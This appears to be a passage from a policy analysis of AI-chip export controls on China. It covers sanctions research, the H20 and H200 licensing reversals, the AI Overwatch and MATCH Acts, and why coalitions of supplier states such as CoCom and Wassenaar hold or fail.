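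Robert Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) accepted only five of the 40 successes in the 1990 edition, which lowers the success rate across its 115 cases to under 5%. Pape attributed 18 of the others to force or the threat of it, found no concession by the target in eight, reclassified six as trade disputes and called three indeterminate. The two rates differ partly because he was testing whether sanctions can replace war in disputes over major political goals. A demand that a country's developers submit to inspections probably falls somewhere between a trade dispute and the security questions Pape had in mind, so neither rate applies directly.

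Both counts also concentrate on sanctions that governments imposed. If a target believes a threat and gives in, no sanction follows, and the case may never be counted. T. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev built the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data to fix this by recording threats as well as sanctions. An early version has 888 cases from 1971 to 2000, and a later one has 1,412 from 1945 to 2005. Daniel Drezner used separate data on threats in economic and regulatory disputes for *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). He found that a significant share of episodes ended at the threat stage and that these brought larger concessions than those that led to sanctions. However, many disputes in these datasets are trade quarrels between friendly countries, and researchers can count only the threats that became public.

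*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) argues that threats of sanctions work better on friends than on enemies. A target that expects future conflict with the sender resists harder, because any concession would strengthen an enemy and invite further demands. A sender is also keener to punish an enemy than a friend. So states impose sanctions mostly on rivals, who concede little, and hesitate to use them on friends. Drezner tested this on the cases that Hufbauer and colleagues collected, on Russian pressure on other former Soviet states, and on American efforts to keep nuclear weapons out of both Koreas. South Korea gave up its programme in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, its protector.

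On Drezner's account, a threat to withhold chips is least likely to work against China and most likely to work against a country that wants to stay friendly with the United States. A country with ties to both Washington and Beijing is in between. It has less reason than China to think a concession would strengthen an enemy, but it may fear losing the other partner if it gives in.

### American reversals on chips for China

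Between April 2025 and November 2026, the United States tightened and loosened its controls on China several times. None of these episodes began as a simple threat to "stop this or lose your supply", but they are still useful evidence of how much loss Washington will accept and what Beijing has learned to expect.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to fit under the American limits. The chip had modest processing power, but its fast memory made it useful for answering users' requests. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip there, which stopped sales. The H20 had brought in $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended that month, about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue. By July the administration had said it would grant licences, and in August Trump announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue from the chip.

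In the game, C turned out to be large and K close to zero. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the reversal to a deal in which China resumed sales of rare-earth magnets, but he also said that Washington wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology. Beijing may have earned the chips by making a concession, or Washington may have wanted to sell them anyway. A target that cannot tell which is true has little reason to concede next time. In any case, Chinese regulators soon discouraged companies from buying the chip.

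The revenue share gave Washington a small stake in continued sales. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) puts the later fee on Nvidia's H200 chip at 25%. Nvidia's licensed data-centre sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 came to $2.4 billion, so the fee would have raised at most $600 million, which is trivial for the federal budget. If the fee makes a president more reluctant to cut off sales, that is more likely because he can present it as a good deal than because of the money.

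In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. The rule BIS published on 15 January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express lists the conditions. Exports may not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. Buyers must follow screening procedures, and an independent tester in the United States must check the chips. A 25% tariff applies to eligible chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

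These conditions protect American buyers and limit who gets the chips. None of them requires the Chinese government to change any policy, so a threat to withdraw the H200 comes with no stated demand. Beijing also restricted imports. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, although several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. That month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

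Beijing's reluctance makes sense if it thinks a later cut-off is likely whatever it does, since building an industry around the H200 would then be a poor investment even at a good price. A wish to protect Huawei and other domestic chipmakers would lead to the same policy, and the import figures are consistent with both motives. Either way, Washington has less leverage. Stopping licensed sales would cost Nvidia only about 2% of its published revenue, which makes the threat easier to carry out, but China would not lose much either if it is already holding the chips at its own border.

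The affiliates rule came closest to an explicit exchange. At the end of September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own half or more. In October Beijing announced new controls on rare earths. The two governments reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, under which each suspended its measure for a year.

On 24 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run two months longer, to 10 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). BIS published the matching suspension on 9 November, a day before the rule would have come back. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS did not change the rule or consider the public comments on it.

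Unlike the chip reversals, the suspension ends automatically. If BIS does nothing, the rule returns, so Washington can carry out its threat without making a new decision. BIS can also reinstate the rule earlier without notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The threat is therefore fairly credible, but the promise to hold off if China complies is weak, because compliance has gained China at most two more months this time. The National Law Review tells exporters that the rule's start date may depend on trade diplomacy as much as on compliance policy.

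### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act would take part of these decisions away from the president. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, under its Republican chairman Brian Mast, advanced it by 42 votes to 2. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the Commerce Department would notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and that Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. This restraint is weak because the president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never used it to stop one. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the vetoes stood.

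The Senate bill of 30 April 2026, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is stricter. It divides data-centre chips into two classes. "Covered" chips start at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for dense designs. "Restricted" chips start at a TPP of 21,000, or at 4,800 if the maker first marketed them after 1 January 2026. BIS would have to refuse every licence to sell restricted chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a "country of concern", a list that starts with China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, is covered but not restricted. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above 21,000. The date clause would also restrict new chips designed to fall just under the higher limit.

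BIS could still grant a licence for covered chips, but only 30 days after sending Congress the application and certifications. Officials would have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support the military or intelligence capabilities of a country of concern, even indirectly, and that the sale would not harm the American lead in installed processing power. Taken literally, these are very hard tests for any large Chinese company to meet. But the certifying officials work for the president, so a president determined to sell could probably get the certifications.

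The April text would also cancel existing licences and refuse all new ones until 14 days after the administration sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. China's conduct would not affect when that freeze ends.

In July a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act became part of the Senate's defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips, a prohibition on blanket licences, and certifications that also cover foundry capacity and remote access. A press account reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) said the ban was two years in the previous version. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill* reported that Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration in September to get the chip provisions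 dropped. The White House added language against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres but had not endorsed the Act by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve attaching the Act to the final defence package, Maggie Eastland reported, citing people familiar with the talks. They told her the bills had changed little, and she describes a ban on Blackwell-class chips of at least 18 months. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and the package still had to pass. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but a year earlier the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority access to advanced chips, passed the Senate and was then dropped from the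 final bill after Nvidia and the White House opposed it.

This time Nvidia was in a weaker position. Huang had admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and Democrats had just won both houses of Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution predicts that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defence bill, because he wants its military spending and money for the Iran war. Beijing could not have removed these domestic reasons for a ban by changing its AI policy.

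### Binding the president or leaving him free to bargain

Supporters of the Act want Trump's own ban on the strongest chips written into statute. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that American firms should not have to queue behind Chinese ones, and it quotes an Alibaba researcher who said the US might have ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. After the H20 and H200 decisions, supporters have reason to doubt that a policy will last if it depends on Trump's preference.

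Schelling argued that a negotiator who has no authority to concede is hard to pressure. Beijing's rare-earth controls were useful to it in 2025 partly because the president could lift American restrictions in return. If lifting them required an act of Congress, the same pressure would take longer to work and might not work at all. Beijing could still retaliate out of anger, or to discourage the next law, but it would have less reason to expect chips in exchange.

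The newsletter Amuse on X makes a full case for presidential discretion. It is openly partisan and discusses the MATCH Act, the related bill on chipmaking machines, but its argument applies here too. It contends that a fixed statutory response strengthens one threat but weakens every offer that depends on the president's freedom to accept something else. Its main evidence is that Beijing, in return for the suspension of the affiliates rule, paused its new rare-earth controls, issued general licences for several critical minerals, and restored exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, which makes simple chips that carmakers need.

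This example is weaker than it looks because Beijing imposed both the new rare-earth controls and the block on Nexperia's exports after the affiliates rule appeared. The suspension therefore largely restored what the United States had before it issued the rule, though the general licences may have been a real gain. The newsletter makes a stronger point when it repeats industry groups' warning that technical definitions in a statute go out of date. A TPP limit that separates strong chips from weak ones in 2026 may barely do so by 2028, and under the April text BIS could not adjust it until two years after the strategy reached Congress.

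The Act is better suited to denial than presidential discretion, which produced every reversal since 2025, and it can slow China down whether or not Beijing believes any promise. It does almost nothing for coercion, because the ban on Blackwell-class chips would apply whatever Beijing did. It would also prevent a president from offering to allow those sales, though that loss seems modest while Trump himself opposes selling Blackwells to China and Beijing has little reason to trust an offer. The expiry date also limits the Act's benefit. An 18-month ban that began in December 2026 would end in June 2028, and a target with chip stocks and a domestic industry may decide to wait.

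A law could also serve coercion if it tied both the cut-off and the return of supply to what the target did. Congress tried this with the Jackson–Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974, which denied normal tariff rates to communist countries that restricted emigration and let the president waive the penalty each year for countries that eased their restrictions. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and cancelled its trade agreement with the United States. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, though the fall had begun before the law passed. China, which was then on much better terms with Washington, received its first waiver in 1979 and normal tariff rates in 1980. Presidents renewed the waiver every year, but Congress could reopen the question each time, so for two decades Chinese exporters could count on normal rates for only a year at a time. In 2000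 Congress voted to make normal trade permanent.

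## What keeps a coalition of supplier states together

A ban passed by Congress binds the American president but not the Dutch and Japanese governments, which license the sale of chipmaking machines, or the South Korean government, whose companies make most high-bandwidth memory. The United States can restrict some foreign sales through the foreign direct product rule, but only as long as allied governments tolerate it. A cut-off that spans several countries therefore lasts only while each of them prefers to stay in. How many have to stay in depends on how their products fit together.

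### Complements and substitutes

Two products are complements if a buyer needs both, like an AI processor and its high-bandwidth memory. They are substitutes if either will do, like memory from SK hynix and memory from Micron.

When a coalition's products are complements, one state can stop the target by withholding an irreplaceable part, whatever the others sell. When they are substitutes, one state that keeps selling defeats the ban, provided its factories can fill the target's orders. Suppose three states each keep to a ban with a probability of 0.8, independently of one another. If each controls a different irreplaceable part, the cut-off fails only if all three break the ban, so it holds with a probability of 1 − 0.2³, or over 99%. If all three sell the same thing, it holds only if all three keep to the ban, which has a probability of 0.8³, or about 51%. A fourth such state would raise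 the first probability and lower the second to 41%.

Jack Hirshleifer drew a similar distinction for public goods in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). On an island ringed by dykes, the height of the lowest dyke determines whether everyone floods. A city under missile attack needs only one of its defence batteries to hit the incoming missile.

The number of governments matters more here than the number of firms, since one government may control several firms. The US government can stop sales by Nvidia, AMD and Google without a coalition, even though their chips are substitutes for one another. The Dutch government can likewise block sales of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines alone, but a Dutch ban on deep ultraviolet machines works only if Japan also bans them. Deep ultraviolet machines can also partly replace extreme ultraviolet ones, as SMIC has shown by using them to make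 AI processors, so controlling a machine that seems irreplaceable may give a government less leverage than expected.

A sole supplier bears most of the cost of a cut-off while its allies share the benefit. Suppose three allies, one of them the sole supplier, each value the target's shortage at 10, and the supplier would lose sales worth 15. The cut-off is worth 30 to the three together, but the supplier gains 10 and loses 15, so it will refuse unless the other two offer it at least 5. Each of those two would prefer the other to pay. They would also lose some sales themselves, since a factory that cannot get lithography machines has less use for their etching machines.

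### Why a member leaves

A coalition of states that sell substitutes has a harder problem, because each member can profit from the others' restraint. Let G be the security a member would lose by leaving, and T any payment it gets, or penalty it avoids, by staying. Let L be the sales it has given up, and B the sales its rivals have given up that it could capture. It stays if

G + T ≥ L + B.

Suppose a member gains 10 in security by staying in the coalition, but by leaving could recover 4 in lost sales and capture another 8 from rivals. Leaving is worth 12 and staying 10, so it leaves unless the others offer it at least 2. If it had no rivals' sales to capture, it would stay without any payment. The more completely the other members withhold supplies, the larger the market a defector can capture.

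One departure also weakens the remaining members' incentive to stay. Suppose the defector's sales ease the target's shortage so much that each remaining member now gains only 4 from withholding. A member that loses 4 in sales by withholding is then indifferent, and any extra business would be enough to make it leave.

Small suppliers have another reason to sell. A country that could meet only a tenth of the target's needs might lose just 1 of its 10 units of security by selling, because the target would still be short. But if ten such countries reason the same way, together they meet all of the target's needs and the cut-off fails.

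Economists have studied the same problem in cartels. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, model an industry of identical firms. Some form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price, while outsiders sell as much as they like at that price. Write M(k) for a member's profit when the cartel has k members, and O(k) for an outsider's. The cartel is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving:

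O(k − 1) ≤ M(k).

It is externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining:

M(k + 1) ≤ O(k).

Firms outside a cartel always earn more than its members, because they get the higher price without cutting output. In one example with simple demand and cost curves, only a three-firm cartel is stable in any industry with more than three firms. The table shows this example for ten firms, with profit under ordinary competition set at 100.

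| Cartel members | A member's profit | An outsider's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101.0 | 102.0 |
| 3 | 102.3 | 104.7 |
| 4 | 104.2 | 108.5 |
| 9 | 125.4 | 157.2 |
| 10 | 133.3 | none |

In a three-firm cartel, each member earns 102.3 and would earn 102.0 if it left, so it stays. In a four-firm cartel, each member earns 104.2 and would earn 104.7 if it left, so it leaves. All ten firms would be a third better off in a complete cartel, but each would do better still by being the only one to quit.

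d'Aspremont and colleagues also prove that some stable cartel exists whenever the number of firms is finite. If the industry consists of countless tiny firms, none does, because a tiny firm can leave without moving the price. Only a few states make advanced chips or the machines behind them, so this part of the theory is encouraging for a chip coalition.

The cartel analogy is limited because a cartel still sells to its customers and profits from the higher price, while a coalition that withholds supply gives up sales in return for security. The stability test also assumes that the other members remain when one leaves. If they would follow, the first to leave gains less business, and a government that foresees this may stay.

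No court can hold states to such a bargain. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no third party can enforce, so each signatory must find it worthwhile to comply. Both of its models imply that when many countries share the resource, such treaties achieve little more than the countries would by acting separately. Economists who model these agreements usually find that members need side payments or links to other issues to do much better. Side payments and links to other issues both raise T in the inequality.

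Penalties also raise T. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. He considers trade restrictions as a way to do this, but warns that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. A state that punishes its allies for selling to a rival harms its own trade with them and may soon need their help on something else.

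### Repeated dealings and costly leadership

States that deal with each other for years have more to lose by cheating. *Instrumental or Symbolic?* (Walentek 2019) models joint sanctions as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by not imposing sanctions, whatever the other does, but both do better if both impose them than if neither does. Each state's sanctions bring its partner a benefit b and cost the state c. Neither state imposes sanctions if the game is played once, but cooperation can last in a repeated game if the chance w of another round is at least c/b. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 4, w must be at least 0.4.

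That threshold leaves out the sales a cheating state could take from its partner. If those sales were worth 8, and the partner would never cooperate again, w would have to be at least 12/18, or about 0.67. Allies whose companies are strong rivals therefore need a longer shared future to keep a ban going.

In statistical tests on the TIES data, Walentek finds that states join multilateral sanctions more often if they have complied with earlier ones and have spent years together in an organisation that coordinates sanctions.

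Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the standard work on how such coalitions form, describes three routes. The states may each want to impose sanctions anyway. They may each prefer to free-ride, and so need to strike a bargain, which an institution can help them keep. Or a powerful state may push the others into joining. Across 99 cases, Martin found more cooperation where an international organisation was involved and where the sanctions were costlier. A leader that accepts heavy losses gives its partners reason to believe it will not quietly resume trading while they still bear losses.

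A different explanation fits the same pattern. Governments probably accept costly sanctions mostly in disputes they care about, and their allies may care about those disputes too. If so, some of the cooperation would have happened even if the leader had not set an example.

### After the bargain

A coalition also has to hold together after allies sign. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, Drezner (2000) tries to explain why several earlier studies found no link, or a negative one, between a coalition's breadth and its success. He uses cases collected by Hufbauer and colleagues to ask whether the problem lies in bargaining or enforcement. In those cases, the leading state had no help in 61 of 110 episodes and significant cooperation in only ten.

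Drezner concludes that sanctions coalitions fail mainly because governments go back on their word, and targets expect this and wait. His data don't support two other explanations. One is that coalitions form only over the hardest disputes, but cooperation was no more common in disputes over territory or between enemies. The other is that smuggling makes the sanctions meaningless, but the average cost to the target was 3.6% of national income with significant cooperation, compared with 1.0% with none.

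In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter stopped most American grain sales to the Soviet Union. Eight days later, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised to limit their own sales and not to exploit the embargo. Within days the Soviets offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina pulled out and signed a five-year grain deal with them that April. Australia and then Canada also sold more, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

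Wheat from one country is an almost perfect substitute for wheat from another, so Argentina could easily replace the United States as a supplier during the grain embargo against the Soviet Union. It kept its own sales, took over American ones and charged a premium, and its government had little to fear from Soviet troops in Afghanistan. An AI developer that lost its chip supplier would have more trouble finding another, because spare capacity in advanced chips is much scarcer than spare wheat.

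In Drezner's statistical tests, wider cooperation among sanctioning states is associated with smaller concessions from the target, unless an international organisation backs the sanctions, in which case it is associated with larger ones. He thinks organisations help mainly by reassuring each member that the others are holding firm, and by giving leaders a way to answer objections from exporters at home. They can also channel payments to wavering members, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. Punishing a state after it defects works less well, because by then the coalition may prefer not to pursue the matter.

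The evidence that informal coalitions do worse than a state acting alone is stronger than the evidence that organisation-backed coalitions do better. Only 24 episodes had an organisation's support. In Drezner's estimates, these coalitions do better than a state acting alone only when cooperation is at or near its widest, and then by a modest margin.

### Whether several states do better than one

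The demands a coalition makes can also divide it. *Multilateral Sanctions and Foreign Policy Success* (Miers and Morgan 2002) uses a spatial model, in which each government's preferred outcome is a point in a space with one dimension per issue. With one issue, the members differ only over how much to ask for. With two or more, the target can look for an offer that some members prefer to the coalition's demand. For example, if one chip supplier mainly wants inspections of a developer's training runs and another mainly wants the developer to stop military work, the target can offer to end the military work but refuse the inspections, which might split the coalition.

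Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, tested this idea on the first version of the TIES data and found that multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones, contrary to most earlier studies. The result depended on how many issues were at stake and whether an international institution was involved. Walentek reports that the most effective sanctions were multilateral ones over a single issue, or over several issues with an institution coordinating them, but cautions that few coalitions in the data made several demands at once, so a few misclassified cases could affect the result.

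*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) reports that 51% of multilateral sanctions succeeded, against 31% of unilateral ones, in the later version of the data. A sanction counts as a success only if the target gave in at least partly. The comparison does not adjust for other differences between the two groups. Multilateral sanctions became more common after the Cold War, when the number of successes was also rising, so part of the gap may reflect the period.

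The two datasets cover different disputes. Hufbauer and colleagues collected mostly prominent political cases, which lasted 6.4 years on average. The TIES cases average 2.4 years, and nearly half are purely trade disputes. Half of the TIES cases with a known ending were over within a year, perhaps before any member had much time to waver. A chip cut-off meant to hold for years looks more like the older, prominent cases, so Drezner's warning about informal coalitions is probably the better guide.

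The studies agree more about institutions. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) reran the TIES tests with many combinations of variables and found that only the involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target were consistently linked to success. But institutions may choose to back sanctions that already have wide support, which would make the institutions look more effective than they are.

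### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The closest precedent for a chip coalition is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its West European allies set up in November 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Japan joined in 1952, and CoCom eventually had 17 members, including every NATO country except Iceland. It met in Paris, kept its proceedings secret and was not based on a treaty.

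Members maintained common lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial products with military uses. A government that wanted to allow the sale of a listed product had to ask for an exception, and any member could veto it. This rule removed much of the temptation to capture rivals' sales, because no member could supply what another had refused without openly breaking the agreement. It also gave governments the kind of reassurance that Drezner describes, since each could see what the others were asking to sell. Exceptions made it easier for members to stay in. In the 1970s the United States was the largest user of them, and European governments suspected it of using its veto to help American companies.

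In CoCom's early years, Washington could also press its allies to comply. The Battle Act of 1951 provided for cutting off American aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Presidents granted waivers when allies broke the rules, but Western Europe depended on American money and troops and had its own reasons to fear the Soviet army. As Europe recovered, the agreement loosened. Members sharply cut the lists of controlled goods in 1954 under British pressure. In 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions that CoCom countries had placed on China during the Korean War, and most other members followed. These allies traded with China while the United States kept its own embargo until 1971.

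The worst dispute arose over goods that CoCom's lists did not cover. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that made parts under American licences. Drezner describes American pressure as a threat to start a trade war with NATO allies. Britain used a statute to forbid several firms from complying, and France ordered an American company's French subsidiary to deliver its compressors. Washington penalised the firms, then lifted the measures in November 1982.

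The European governments wanted the Soviet gas, and their factories needed the pipeline orders in a recession. The governments also doubted that stopping the pipeline would help Poland. The United States, meanwhile, was sacrificing little itself. Reagan had ended the grain embargo the year before, and American farmers were still selling to the Soviet Union while he asked European manufacturers to give up their contracts. Martin's finding that states are more likely to join sanctions when the leading state accepts losses of its own suggests that this was a poor way to recruit allies, though the Europeans might have refused even if Washington had stopped the grain.

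Cheating by companies also weakened CoCom, because each member policed its own exporters. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. The export papers described simpler machines that did not need CoCom's approval. The machines needed the controllers, so either government could have stopped the sale by checking it properly. Neither did, and the sale came to light only after a former employee of the trading company involved wrote to CoCom in 1985.

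The public learned in 1987 that a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg had illegally sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, although the parent company denied knowing about the sale. Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports, and in 1988 Congress barred both groups from American government contracts for three years. American officials claimed that the machines had badly damaged their ability to track Soviet submarines, but the submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived, so the damage is uncertain. The episode shows that an angry enough leading state could make an ally tighten its enforcement, at least when the ally relied on the American market.

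It is hard to say how much CoCom held the Soviet Union back. Soviet computing fell well behind, and Soviet engineers resorted to copying IBM machines, but a planned economy might have lagged without any embargo. CoCom held together because its members faced a single adversary, whose army stood in the middle of Europe, and because the United States led the group and paid for much of the other members' defence. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, most of the security gain from withholding exports disappeared, but members were still losing sales. They agreed in November 1993 to wind CoCom up, and it closed on 31 March 1994.

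### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and now has about forty members, including Russia. It has no designated target. Its members agree on common lists of arms and sensitive technology, but each licenses its own exports and none can veto another's. A member that approves a sale of certain sensitive goods after another has refused an essentially identical one is supposed to report it within 60 days, but the customer may already have the goods by then.

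The Wassenaar Arrangement leaves members free to take the sales that others give up, with no penalty beyond some embarrassment. Its membership also matches the compute supply chain poorly, since it includes South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands but not Taiwan, Singapore or China.

Any Wassenaar member can block a new control, because changes to the lists need everyone's consent, whereas CoCom let any member block a sale. This became a serious problem after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because Western governments wanted new limits on chipmaking and quantum technology and Russia still had a vote. Several members have since adopted matching controls under their own laws. In September 2024, for example, the United States published rules that waive its licence requirement for certain exports to countries with equivalent controls. The Dutch and Japanese restrictions on chipmaking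 machines are also national measures, and no committee reviews the licences each government grants.

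## The United States, the Netherlands and Japan: a coalition under strain

The Netherlands and Japan license exports of chipmaking machines under their own laws, so either could leave the coalition by relaxing a rule. Under the inequality for coalition members, each stays only if the security it gains, plus any payment it receives or penalty it avoids, is worth at least as much as the sales it loses by staying plus those it could take from rivals by leaving.

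Chip equipment makers in all three countries lose substantial sales when exports to China are restricted. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025, according to Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026). The MATCH Act, which Congress is considering, puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China accounts for a larger share of revenue at Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan than at ASML, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

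The United States, the Netherlands and Japan differ in how many sales they could take from one another. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet machines, so the Dutch have no rival's sales to capture there. Its only competitor in immersion machines, the deep ultraviolet machines that print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, is Japan's Nikon. But American and Japanese firms compete directly in the machines that etch wafers and coat them with thin films. If Washington stops American companies from selling those, Tokyo Electron can take the orders. Japan is therefore the most tempted to capture rivals' sales, while the Dutch mostly want ASML to keep selling what it already sells.

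### From a lapsed licence to shared controls, 2019 to 2024

In 2019 ASML was waiting to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer. According to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, the machine had too little American content for Washington to block the sale under the rules then in force, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised it with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine. The newsletter is partisan, but Reuters gave much the same account in January 2020.

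Besides the intelligence, the Dutch may have considered ASML's dependence on American parts. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that a White House official had told Dutch diplomats that ASML's machines would not work without these parts, and that Washington could restrict them. If that report is right, the Dutch let the licence lapse knowing that ASML might lose far more than one sale if they refused Washington.

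The United States imposed its broad controls in October 2022, before its allies acted. The controls covered American machines and staff, and Lam Research, a Californian maker of etching machines, told investors it would lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023. Japan's toolmakers faced no matching restriction for another nine months. Washington accepted that its companies would lose sales and that rivals could take them, presumably because it expected its allies to follow.

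Japan and the Netherlands followed the United States, at least in part. Officials from the three governments reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but published no text. Japan and the Netherlands then introduced export rules that did not name China. From 23 July, Japan required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment going anywhere except 42 friendly countries and territories. From 1 September, the Dutch required licences for ASML's newer immersion machines, starting with the NXT:2000i, and for some coating equipment.

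In a March 2023 letter to parliament, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, gave her government's own reasons, which were to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable military uses, avoid long-term strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. A government under American pressure would want to offer reasons like these anyway, so the letter is weak evidence of its motives. The rule itself is better evidence, because it left out two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which Chinese factories can also use to make advanced chips.

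Washington filled that gap in October 2023 by claiming authority over machines of this class with any American content if they were going to an advanced Chinese chip factory, unless the exporting country already controlled them. ASML then needed American licences for the two older models. In September 2024 the Dutch added both to their own controls, and ASML told its shareholders that it would now apply to The Hague for licences instead of Washington.

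The Dutch gave up very little in the transfer, because American rules already restricted the sales, and Dutch officials gained the power to decide the applications. Washington took the same approach in December 2024, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to a wide range of chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and some other countries with controls of their own.

### What the MATCH Act would require

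The MATCH Act would turn this practice into a legal duty with a deadline. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced their version eleven days later.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would have officials list chipmaking equipment that China and other "countries of concern" do not produce in sufficient volume and at comparable quality. Sufficient volume means enough to meet 75% of those countries' current demand. Quality is comparable if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as happy to use the Chinese machine as the market leader's. Regardless of these tests, the list would have to include every deep ultraviolet immersion machine, as well as cryogenic etching equipment and the tools that make the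 vertical connections in stacked chips.

Countrywide controls would require a licence to send listed machines anywhere in China or service them there, with a policy of refusal. They would exempt existing foreign-owned factories, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an. A second, broader restriction would stop almost any equipment from reaching "covered" factories. These include Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, and every plant belonging to SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the foundry Hua Hong, Huawei, or any Chinese toolmaker. Even an SMIC plant that makes simple chips for washing machines would be covered.

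The House version is milder in some ways and stricter in others. The table compares the Senate bill with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Baumgartner filed for the defence bill in June.

| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Export licences | Policy of refusal | Presumption of refusal |
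| Servicing covered factories | Licence, with a policy of refusal | Licence |
| What triggers controls on an ally's firms | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm security | Officials do not certify that all allies have aligned |
| Expiry | None | Five years |

Under the House text, officials would also certify each year that they review servicing applications by the same standard as export applications, so servicing licences might be nearly as hard to get.

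Both versions would first require American officials to ask the allied governments for matching controls at once, and to report to Congress on progress and on incentives that might help. An ally could write its own rules as long as they had the "same practical effect" as the American ones. This equivalence test covers what an ally blocks in practice as well as what its law covers. The Dutch already require licences for immersion machines, but they would fail the test if they kept approving sales that Washington would refuse.

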